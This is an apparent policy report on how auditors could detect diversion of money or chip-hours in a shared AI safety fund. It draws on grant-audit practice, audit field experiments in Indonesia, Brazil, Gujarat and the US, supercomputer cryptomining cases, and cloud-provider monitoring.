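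Within a programme, the auditor can find undeclared spending by tracing payments from the bank statement to the ledger, the invoice and the thing bought. Tracing claimed costs back to bank payments can also reveal costs that were never incurred. If a cost breaks the rules, lacks documents or looks unreasonable, the auditor records it as a "questioned cost", and the funder decides whether to demand the money back.

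A large fund makes too many payments for anyone to check them all. Auditors often sample by value, which makes a $50,000 payment ten times as likely to come up as a $5,000 one. If recipients misspent 5% of the money, 60 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one misspent payment:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If they misspent only 0.5%, the chance would be 26%.

An auditor also has to recognise a misspent payment, which is hardest with salaries. Federal rules require an employee's time records to cover all their paid work and to add up to no more than 100%. Auditors compare these records with the employee's leave, travel and other projects. Someone who charges 60% of a salary to each of two grants has charged 120%, but an auditor who sees only one grant's records will find nothing wrong. The DSIT agreement bans undeclared duplicate funding for this reason and requires recipients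 to declare other contributions to the same work.

Complete time records can still be inaccurate. If a researcher signs for 40 hours of safety testing but spends half of them on a product, the time sheet will look correct. To discover this mislabelled use, the auditor would have to talk to the researcher's colleagues or examine the work. If the auditor's checks exposed only one in ten of the misspent payments they covered, the 95% chance above would fall to 26%.

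Purchases from related parties need a separate check. A grantee might buy real but overpriced equipment from a company owned by its director's brother. Auditors look at ownership records, declarations of interest and competing bids. In a joint AI fund, the related party could be a contributor, such as Google or Microsoft, that gets part of the grant back by renting computing power to the grantee. The rental may be the best available deal, so the auditor would need to compare prices before objecting.

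Such spending can escape notice for years. In 2013, Northwestern University paid $2.93 million to settle US government claims that, between 2003 and 2010, cancer researcher Charles Bennett had charged federal grants for family trips and for consulting fees to relatives and friends. The settlement did not establish that the claims were true. A university of that size needed a Single Audit every year, but the case began when a purchasing coordinator in Bennett's department sued under a law that rewards whistleblowers.

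The audited organisation usually chooses and pays its Single Audit auditor, so Single Audits are not independent in the sense used here. Their quality has also varied. In 2007, the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a group of federal inspectors general, reported on a sample of 208 Single Audits. It estimated that only about half of all Single Audits were acceptable and about a third were unacceptable, often because the auditors had not documented the required tests. But the weak audits were mostly of smaller organisations, and the acceptable ones covered more than 90% of the money in the sample.

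### Why an error rate is not a fraud rate

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, estimates each year how much EU spending breaks the rules. It takes a random sample of payments, works out how much of each one should not have been paid, and extrapolates to the budget. The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure* gives an error rate of 3.2% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2023 for the part of the budget that consists mostly of research. Many of the errors were in personnel costs.

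The Court found measurable errors in 26 of the 99 projects it examined from the EU's Horizon research programmes, according to Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish site about EU research funding. Most of the errors affected only part of a project's costs. If the 3.2% error rate covers roughly the same spending as this sample, about 12% of the money the Court checked in the affected projects was wrongly claimed (3.2 ÷ 0.26). The newer projects in the sample did no better than the older ones, even though the EU had simplified their cost rules.

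The estimated error rate for all EU spending rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 3.8% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details*. Both rates are well above the 2% at which the European Court of Auditors considers errors material. The rise may not be real, because the margin of error for 2024 ran from 2.6% to 4.6%.

An error is any spending that breaks the rules, including an honest claim for an ineligible cost or a purchase without the required competition. The Court cautions that its error rate does not measure fraud, inefficiency or waste, as dpa-AFX's *Fehlerquote bei EU-Geldern bleibt hoch* reported in October 2026. For 2024, the Court referred 19 cases of suspected fraud to the EU's anti-fraud office, but that number covers only what its auditors suspected. The true amount of fraud could be lower than the error rate, because errors include honest mistakes, or higher,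 because a careful fraudster with convincing documents would add nothing to the rate.

A joint safety fund would have the same difficulty. If 3.2% of a $100 million fund's spending broke some rule in an ordinary year, the errors would total $3.2 million. An auditor who looked only at that total could miss a deliberate diversion of $1 million, much as a nuclear inspector can miss a small theft of plutonium that falls within measurement error. The auditor has an advantage over the inspector, though, because every questioned payment has a name and a document attached, and the auditor can ask somebody about it.

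A fund could avoid most cost checks by paying for results. The EU's pandemic recovery fund releases money when a country meets agreed targets, but the auditors still found that 9 of its 37 payments in 2025 broke the rules. In some cases, governments had weakened the targets. Luxembourg, for example, had promised a telemedicine application for all its residents but built one for a small group, and the Council of the EU approved the change. A safety fund that paid for results would need someone independent of the recipient to approve any change to the targets.

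### Who discovers fraud

Most evidence on how fraud is discovered concerns companies. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
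|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 2% |

The remaining cases were discovered in other ways, such as through account reconciliation or by accident. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers. Tips lead by a wide margin, but the exact shares are uncertain because a table of losses in the same report, which covers only 1,044 cases, puts tips at 33% and external audits at 3.5%.

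Of these organisations, 83% had their financial statements externally audited, so external audits first revealed at most about 2.4% of the known frauds in that group (2 ÷ 83). This isn't the probability that an external audit detects a fraud, because a tip may have arrived before the auditor did. Financial statement audits are also designed to find errors large enough to mislead investors, while the median loss here was $104,000. A grant audit that traces individual payments should detect more.

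Internal auditors made up 22% of the survey's respondents and external auditors 2%, which probably biases the results in favour of internal audit. The sample also leaves out undetected frauds and any that the prospect of an audit prevented.

According to ACFE, organisations that used surprise audits had 50% lower median losses and detected frauds in half the time. Those organisations may simply have been better run, so randomised trials of audits are more informative. Organisations with formal channels for reporting fraud lost a median of $100,000 per case, compared with $150,000 at those without them, but they too may have been better run.

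In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old books. Investors and journalists also looked at these companies more closely.

Suppose that Andersen's clients had been committing fraud at the same rate, f, as other large companies. Let d be the normal chance that a fraud comes to light, and D the higher chance for a former Andersen client. The rate of exposed fraud is then f × d at ordinary companies and f × D at Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown f:

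(f × d) / (f × D) = d/D

Dyck and his colleagues estimated that frauds were about one-third as likely to be detected in normal times as under heightened scrutiny. Even heightened scrutiny cannot detect more than 100% of frauds, so at most about a third come to light in normal times. They also estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

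The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud at twice the normal rate, the same data would imply that up to two-thirds of frauds are detected. The researchers compared the two groups before Andersen's collapse and found no sign of such a difference. Securities fraud is also a different offence from misusing a grant, so the one-third figure can't be applied to a pool. The same method might still work for a pool if several members had to change auditors at once for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

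The statistics on tips suggest that a pool should give staff a protected way to contact its auditor directly. Engineers are likely to know that a "safety" job was product work long before an outsider could infer it from the accounts. Direct contact is less useful for detecting displacement, because an employee who sees a safety budget shrink may have no rule violation to report.

### When the books are perfect and nothing is added

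In the earlier displacement example, a developer pays $30 million into the fund and cuts its own safety budget from $50 million to $20 million. Nobody has falsified anything, so an auditor can trace the $30 million through the fund to genuine safety work, and an audit of the developer will confirm the other $20 million.

The amount of research the contribution added is:

added = own spending + contribution − baseline

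The baseline is what the developer would have spent on safety without the pool, and the verdict depends on it:

| Baseline | Own spending | Contribution | Research added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | $20 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | None |
| $60 million | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million |

Last year's budget suggests a baseline of $50 million. But if the company was short of cash and would have cut its safety budget to $35 million without the pool, the pool preserved some safety research. If the company was growing quickly and would have raised that budget to $60 million, the pool reduced the total amount of safety research.

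Economists have studied the same problem in foreign aid for decades. A donor pays for a school, and the government spends the money it had set aside for that school on something else. They call such money fungible, meaning that one dollar can take the place of another. The donor's auditors will find the school where it should be. (In aid it is the recipient that cuts its own spending, while in the pool it is the contributor, but the calculation is the same.)

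Studies usually compare many countries over many years to estimate how much a government's own spending on a sector changes when aid to that sector rises by a dollar. Displacement is full if spending falls by a dollar and zero if it doesn't change. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) found that governments receiving cheap loans for agriculture, education and energy reduced their own spending on those sectors, while loans for transport and communication were spent as intended. Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack found little displacement in Indonesia and a great deal in the Dominican Republic, so no general rate can be assumed for a new case.

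The estimates are also sensitive to the data. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries*, estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) found that this result did not hold up once they removed outlying observations. Nicolas Van de Sijpe (2013) pointed out that some aid, such as foreign experts paid directly by the donor, never passes through the recipient's budget. Researchers who count it as aid but look for it in the government's accounts can mistake its absence for a cut in the government's own spending. He found that this kind of aid displaced at most a small amount of government spending on health and education. An auditor of a pool could make a similar mistake if a developer contributed staff or computing credits and the fund valued them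 differently from the developer.

A pool would provide far less data than the aid researchers had. Three developers with five years of accounts would provide 15 observations, too few to separate the pool's effect from other changes in the industry. The timing of contributions may also be misleading. A developer that had already decided to close a safety team might make a generous payment to limit criticism, and the payment would then appear to have caused the closure.

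The auditor would also need figures for safety spending in the several years before the pool began, all measured under one definition. Such figures are hard to find. When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it wrote that it invests heavily in its own alignment and safety research, but gave no amount. There is no evidence that OpenAI cut this research to pay for the gift, but outsiders cannot check this from the announcement.

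The members could write a baseline into the agreement instead of estimating one. US education law has a rule like this, called maintenance of effort, under which a school district can lose some federal money if its own spending falls below 90% of the previous year's level. Single Audits test such rules wherever a federal programme has them. Under a 90% rule, the developer in the example would have to spend at least $45 million on safety outside the fund, so its cut to $20 million would be a clear breach, and an ordinary auditor could prove it from the accounts.

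The developer might respond by counting $25 million of existing reliability work as safety spending. The agreement would therefore have to define safety spending before the first contribution and apply the same definition to earlier years. The 90% allowance would also let a developer cut its safety budget gradually, from $50 million to about $36 million in three years. A fast-growing developer could keep its safety budget flat, double its spending on capability research, and still comply.

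## Experiments on random, unannounced and independent audits

In a field experiment on audits, chance decides who faces which kind of audit, so the groups being compared should otherwise be alike. Economists have studied such experiments on village roads in Indonesia, town budgets in Brazil and factory pollution in India. A fourth study, of air pollution in the United States, uses a public calendar instead of a lottery.

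These studies measure both detection, where an audit finds a diversion that has taken place, and deterrence, where the prospect of an audit stops someone from attempting one. Suppose the members of a pool would divert chips ten times a year if nobody checked, but only six times if an audit were announced. The audit would deter four diversions, but it might not find any of the remaining six. If the members noticed that, they would probably go back to diverting chips ten times a year.

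If an auditor reports five diversions one year and three the next, there may have been fewer diversions, or the auditor may have missed more of them. Researchers need evidence other than the auditor's reports to tell which happened.

### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether a higher probability of an audit reduces theft. An Indonesian government programme was giving villages about $8,800 each, often to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of the projects. Olken randomly selected 283 of 608 villages to be told, before they started building, that they were certain to be audited. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

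To estimate what each road had cost, engineers dug ten holes in it, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared this estimate with the amount the village said it had spent. Some sand is lost during construction even when nobody steals any, so he also built four short test roads with known quantities of material and used them to correct for normal losses. A pool could measure its own normal losses by running a known set of jobs and recording how many chip-hours go to crashes and restarts.

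About 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages without the audit threat, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058). When Olken included culverts and other small works, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant, but one version of the analysis for the road alone gave only 4.8 points. He settled on an average of about eight points.

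This effect was deterrence, since the engineers finished measuring before the final round of audits began. The threat of an audit also had about the same effect in villages that auditors had already visited during construction as in villages they had not yet visited.

The auditors were much less successful at detection. They found problems in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as breaking the rules for inviting bids (38% of villages) or lacking receipts for some spending (17%). Villages that the auditors gave better administrative scores tended to have less money missing, so the auditors could tell roughly which villages were worse, but they could rarely prove theft. That may be why about a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. In terms of the inspection game described earlier, the probability of an audit was 1, but the probability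 that it would lead to a penalty was still low.

Some of the wrongdoing may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors did not check. The threat of an audit made a relative of the project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project. Olken treats this as only suggestive evidence of nepotism, because relatives might also have been more reliable workers. A strict count of chip-hours in a pool could similarly lead members to mislabel jobs instead of hiding them.

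Olken separately tested anonymous comment forms, on which villagers could report problems. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, though not every estimate was statistically significant. Forms handed out by neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government had no measurable effect and came back with more favourable comments. These results add to the case for letting a pool's staff contact the auditor directly.

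The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suspects that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%. He also warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back. The experiment didn't test the effect of surprise or independence, because the villages knew an audit was coming and the same government agency carried out all the audits.

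### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each, checking accounts and visiting building sites. By February 2015, the comptroller had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which had been drawn more than once.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Corruption was 8% lower, in relative terms, in those with a past audit. The equivalent reduction in Olken's villages was about 30%, but those villages were certain to be audited, while the Brazilian mayors faced only the possibility of another audit.

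Audits were assigned by lottery and hard to predict for every municipality in the comparison, so the study can't show whether surprise audits work better than scheduled ones. It is closer to a test of how audit frequency affects corruption, because an earlier audit probably made mayors think another was more likely. Avis and colleagues also found that in places with local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors heard about those audits and worried about being audited themselves.

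The risk of legal action seems to have deterred mayors more than the risk of losing votes. A past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%, and in the researchers' model, legal costs account for 72% of the fall in corruption. That share depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors think, so it is less certain than the 8% fall itself.

Avis and his colleagues measured corruption only by what the auditors found. Municipalities with a past audit may have become more honest, or they may have become better at hiding corruption. The researchers tested the second explanation and found no support for it, but they had no independent physical checks, such as digging up roads, to confirm this. The 8% figure measures deterrence only if the auditors were equally good at finding corruption in municipalities with and without a past audit.

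Avis and colleagues discuss two other studies, one on the effect of a higher audit risk and one on whether the effects of audits last. In 2009, Brazil's comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and Zamboni and Litschig found that it reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe found that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds. The contrast with Brazil fits the idea that surprise matters, but the two places differ in many other ways.

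### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, from auditors the factories choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, although taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

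The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly assigned about half of them to the new rules for two years. The rules changed four things:

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Researchers randomly chose each plant's auditor | A low fee might still not cover the cost of the work |
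| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year | Plants could still look for a lenient auditor or pay bribes |
| Re-checks | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later | Auditors who wanted plants to rehire them would still benefit from being lenient |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000 | Nobody could measure accuracy without the re-checks |

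Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced that share by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5%.

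This experiment provides direct evidence about detection, because the researchers could compare each auditor's reading with an independent one. It is also the best evidence here that independence matters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the experiment.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each change, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test different combinations of the changes in separate groups. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began for all these plants at once, at the start of the second year, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

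The new system also deterred some pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A few old-system plants with extreme readings account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

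The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Plants with small violations had little reason to clean up even if an auditor reported them accurately. An accurate audit of a pool would have the same weakness if the members had not agreed on a penalty.

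In the experiment by Duflo and her colleagues, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, which let a plant turn on its pollution controls for the day. Only the re-checks were unannounced, so the experiment did not test surprise audits. It also lasted just two years, and plants might eventually have found ways to influence the re-checkers.

A pool could adopt all these measures fairly easily. Members would pay for several years of audits in advance, someone outside the pool would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random share of their checks. An auditor whose next contract depends on the AI company it audits has the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat.

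### Air pollution on monitored days

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) measured how a published monitoring schedule affects air quality in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures airborne particles at more than 1,200 sites to check whether counties meet legal limits. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily measurement cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with about $21,000 for measurement every sixth day. Many sites therefore measure every sixth day, on dates the agency publishes in advance.

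Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good.

Weather and the working week are unlikely to explain the gap, because neither follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found that the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and that sites with daily monitoring had no gap. Local governments may have helped cause the gap, because cities were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were on.

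The monitors in Zou's study ran on a schedule known in advance. They deterred some pollution on the days they ran and apparently none on the others. Zou did not compare this schedule with a random one, so the study can't show how much better a random one would have worked. Random monitoring would have made the readings more representative, because nobody could have prepared for them. It might not have made the air cleaner, because cities could have responded by giving up their special efforts on monitored days rather than by making a constant effort.

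A monitor can also fail to record on days it is supposed to run. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors tended to go offline when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City recorded 33% less often on days with pollution alerts. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

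The EPA discourages such gaps at power plants in its Acid Rain Program. In a podcast from Resources, an environmental policy publication, Zou explained that if a plant is missing too many readings, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent value. The plant then gains nothing by switching off its monitor, and few readings are missing. A pool could similarly count unlogged chip-hours as diverted, beyond a small allowance for ordinary faults.

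### Would the results hold for AI developers?

These effect sizes can't be applied to a pool, because a village could steal only part of a few thousand dollars, while a few weeks of extra computing might be worth millions to an AI developer. The incentives behind the results are more general, since AI companies also prefer lenient auditors and can also plan around scheduled audits. But audits of a pool would be harder to test than audits in these settings, and perhaps less effective.

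| Setting | Outside measure of the truth | Audited parties | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village roads in Indonesia | Engineers' cost estimates | 608 villages | Public embarrassment, repayment |
| Municipal spending in Brazil | None | 1,949 municipalities | Legal action, lost elections |
| Factory pollution in Gujarat | Repeat measurements | 473 plants | Closure, loss of power |
| Air quality in the United States | Satellite data | More than 600 counties | Stricter permits, loss of highway funding |
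| Example AI pool | None yet | 3 developers | Whatever the agreement sets |

Olken's engineers could dig up a road months after the village had finished it. A chip-hour leaves no similar physical evidence, so a researcher would have no independent measure of how many diversions an auditor had missed.

The pool could estimate how often its auditor detects diversion by planting tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the members' consent, an outsider could plant harmless discrepancies in the pool's records or run a few mislabelled jobs. If the auditor found eight out of ten, the best estimate of the detection probability would be 80%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. The estimate would also apply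 only to the kinds of diversion the outsider planted.

Three developers are also far too few for an experiment like Olken's. Missing spending varied widely between his villages, with a standard deviation of 34.3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.5 points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need this many villages in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (2.8 × 34.3 / 8.5)² ≈ 255

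The 2.8 is 1.96, for the significance level, plus 0.84, for the 80% chance. The formula treats villages as independent, so the real number would be higher.

A pool could get more data points by randomly choosing which weeks to audit and comparing them with the other weeks. However, the members would talk to each other and remember past audits, so an audit in one week could affect behaviour in the next. Olken faced a similar problem with villages whose officials knew each other, so he assigned whole subdistricts to the same treatment. A pool of three developers could not do this because it has no separate group to keep uninformed.

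Having few members also weakens a pool's penalties. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and can close one without much effect on the rest. If three developers contribute equally to a pool, expelling one would remove a third of its resources, so a member may doubt that the others would expel it. There would also be no past cases to show what happens to a member who cheats. Gujarat's regulator sometimes made a plant post a bank guarantee against future violations. A pool could require a similar deposit from every member at the start, so that the others could penalise a diversion without expelling anyone.

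## Misuse of shared supercomputers and clouds

Research groups have shared supercomputers for decades, and their operators allot and count computing time much as a pool shared by AI developers would have to. The machines keep records as they run, and operators have occasionally caught people using them for unauthorized purposes.

### How a shared machine allots and records time

A research group usually applies for time by describing a project. If the operator accepts it, the group gets a project account with a quota, such as 500,000 chip-hours over a year. Its members then submit jobs to a scheduler, the software that controls which jobs run on which chips and when. A job that needs 512 chips for 24 hours will use 12,288 chip-hours, and the scheduler can reject it if the account has fewer left. When the job ends, the scheduler records the user, project, chips, and start and end times in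 the job log. The operator totals these records in usage reports.

These records will show when a group exceeds its quota. They are weaker evidence of what a job did, because the scheduler records only which chips it assigned, and the user writes the description. An administrator may also be able to start work without the scheduler, which would leave no entry in the job log. This matters most in a pool whose members keep their own chips, since each member's administrators work for the company under audit.

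Two large public examples of shared computing are EuroHPC, which funds supercomputers across Europe, and the US National AI Research Resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats both as publicly funded computing power pooled for broad access. *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists EuroHPC allocations of six months for AI in science and 12 months for regular, development and extreme-scale projects. Decisions take up to three weeks for development projects and up to six months for extreme-scale projects, which also need approval from the Governing Board of EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the programme. Reviewers therefore examine a project's purpose carefully before it starts computing. If the next check came only when the allocation ended, a diversion could go unnoticed for a year.

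EuroHPC allots access time, which the proposed regulation defines as computing time made available to users "to execute their computer programmes" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, 2020). This definition covers how much time users get but not what their programs do, so any limit on purpose has to come from other rules, such as the terms of the call under which a project applied. A pool agreement that promised only access time in this sense would let a member run any program.

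The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the US resource, has an Office of Inspector General that can investigate anyone who receives NSF awards. The office is independent of NSF's managers because the inspector general reports directly to Congress and the National Science Board, according to the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have monitors who were users or accountable to them, and penalties that grew with the offence. Rival AI developers would have to leave the monitoring to an outsider, but graduated penalties would suit a pool well, because members who would hesitate to expel one another might still agree to cut an offender's quota for a month.

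### Three cases of unauthorised mining

The best-known cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by performing calculations. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth between $8,000 and $10,000. He still profited because NSF paid for the machines. If a chip-hour cost $2, $150,000 would buy 75,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the example pool's monthly chip-hours.

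The inspector general learned of the mining from reports, but it is unclear how the senders noticed it. The researcher claimed he was testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests, and both noted that he might have tried to conceal what he was doing. NSF ended his access to all the supercomputers it funds and suspended him from awards across the US government. He later agreed to an 18-month exclusion and 100 hours of community service.

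By the time the government auctioned the coins, their price had risen so much that NSF received almost $820,000, roughly five times the cost of the computing. A pool of AI developers could not count on recovering its losses this way, because if a member trained a product on diverted chips, the others would have nothing to auction.

A case at NSF also shows why people might hesitate to report misuse. In 2018, the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, found reasonable grounds to believe that NSF had twice retaliated against an employee, partly because of his perceived contact with the inspector general. Engineers who know about a diversion might expect similar retaliation from their employer unless the pool agreement protects them.

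The second case happened at a closed nuclear research centre in Sarov, Russia, which has some of the country's most powerful supercomputers. When news of the arrests broke in February 2018, a spokeswoman for the centre called the mining an attempt that security had "stopped in time", according to AFP's *Russians held for 'mining bitcoin' at top nuclear lab* (2018). But according to court materials reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), the mining took place between May and September 2017, mostly at night on computers nobody else was using, and cost the centre $17,700. The court convicted three employees. One went to prison for three years and three months, another received a suspended sentence of four years, and the third paid a fine of $7,000.

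According to RFE/RL's *Russian Nuclear Supercomputer 'Caught Mining Bitcoin'* (2018), the centre's press service told a Russian news channel that security staff discovered the mining when an employee tried to connect the supercomputer to the internet. If both this account and the court's dates are right, months of unauthorised computing apparently went unnoticed until the attempted connection. A pool member training a model would not need an outside connection while the job ran, so monitoring for such connections might never detect it.

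An auditor would also miss night-time work on idle machines if the operator recorded all unlogged capacity as idle. Unannounced visits would not help if they always took place during office hours.

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe. The BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining* reported that at least a dozen had shut down. The attacks affected ARCHER, a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and its users lost access on 11 May. A German journalist counted at least nine attacks in his country, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, a network of research computing centres, analysed two incidents and concluded that the attacker was moving between victims with stolen login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ARCHER's operators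 had to replace every password and login key, and that the machine was still offline several days later. The value of the stolen computing time is unknown.

Some operators learned of the attacks from each other. Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* gives a timeline of the response at the University of Bath, which includes a mailing-list email about ARCHER that a colleague forwarded late on 11 May. The grid's security team also published malware samples and other signs of intrusion for operators to look for. Members of a pool could warn each other in the same way, although rivals might be reluctant to admit a break-in.

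Stolen credentials complicate an audit because the job log records the attacker's jobs under the account holder's name. An auditor who found an unauthorised job under a member's name would have to rule out a break-in before accusing the member, and a guilty member could falsely claim a break-in. In at least one German case, the attacker reportedly had full administrator rights, which usually include the power to alter records. The auditor would therefore need a copy of the log that the machine's administrators cannot change.

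We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because nobody can count the misuse that stayed hidden. Operators could have caught all of three attempts, or 1% of 300. The discovered cases are probably also unusual. Mining stands out on a research machine, while a scientist who used an allocation for a different scientific project would run ordinary-looking software. In all three cases, the operators were also victims who wanted to catch the culprits. If a pool member diverted chips that it operated itself, its managers would have no reason to report it to the police.

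### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers normally cannot inspect their customers' code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could still use providers to check on AI developers, because providers' billing and maintenance records reveal a good deal. The paper draws on published policies and six interviews with commercial providers.

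| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, data traffic between computers | Yes | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| Measurements of each computer | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
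| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

A provider can use billing records alone to estimate the most computing a customer could have done, which is also the upper limit for any single job. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the share of top speed that such chips usually reach. Counters inside the chips, which record the instructions executed, give a closer estimate.

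Power measurements could help expose work on supposedly idle machines, as at Sarov, because a computer draws considerably more power when it is working. If each chip in the example pool draws 700 watts when working and 100 watts when idle, the cluster draws 6.4 megawatts with 9,000 chips working and 1,000 idle. If 200 of the idle chips were secretly working, they would add 0.12 megawatts, or about 2%. An auditor with one meter for the whole building might mistake that for ordinary variation, since power use does not rise in exact proportion to the work done. With a meter on each computer, the auditor would see chips that the log lists as idle drawing seven times the expected power.

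None of this shows what the work was for. Heim and colleagues concede that a provider cannot currently verify which data a customer used, or whether a particular test of a model took place, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Members of a safety pool would want to know both. Devices added to a data centre to verify its computations might eventually provide some of this information.

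The proposal works best when the provider and the customer are separate companies. Some leading AI developers run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to internal use, so that a company could not escape them by not listing itself as a customer. But the company under audit would then supply the records, so the auditor would need to compare them with evidence the company does not control, such as readings from the electricity supplier's meter.

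### Recognising a job from its records

Software can sometimes use measurements like these to identify what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues cite a public dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. In 2022, researchers used this data to train classifiers that could tell ten AI model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. Other studies reached similar accuracy on different kinds of supercomputer jobs, in some cases from power use alone.

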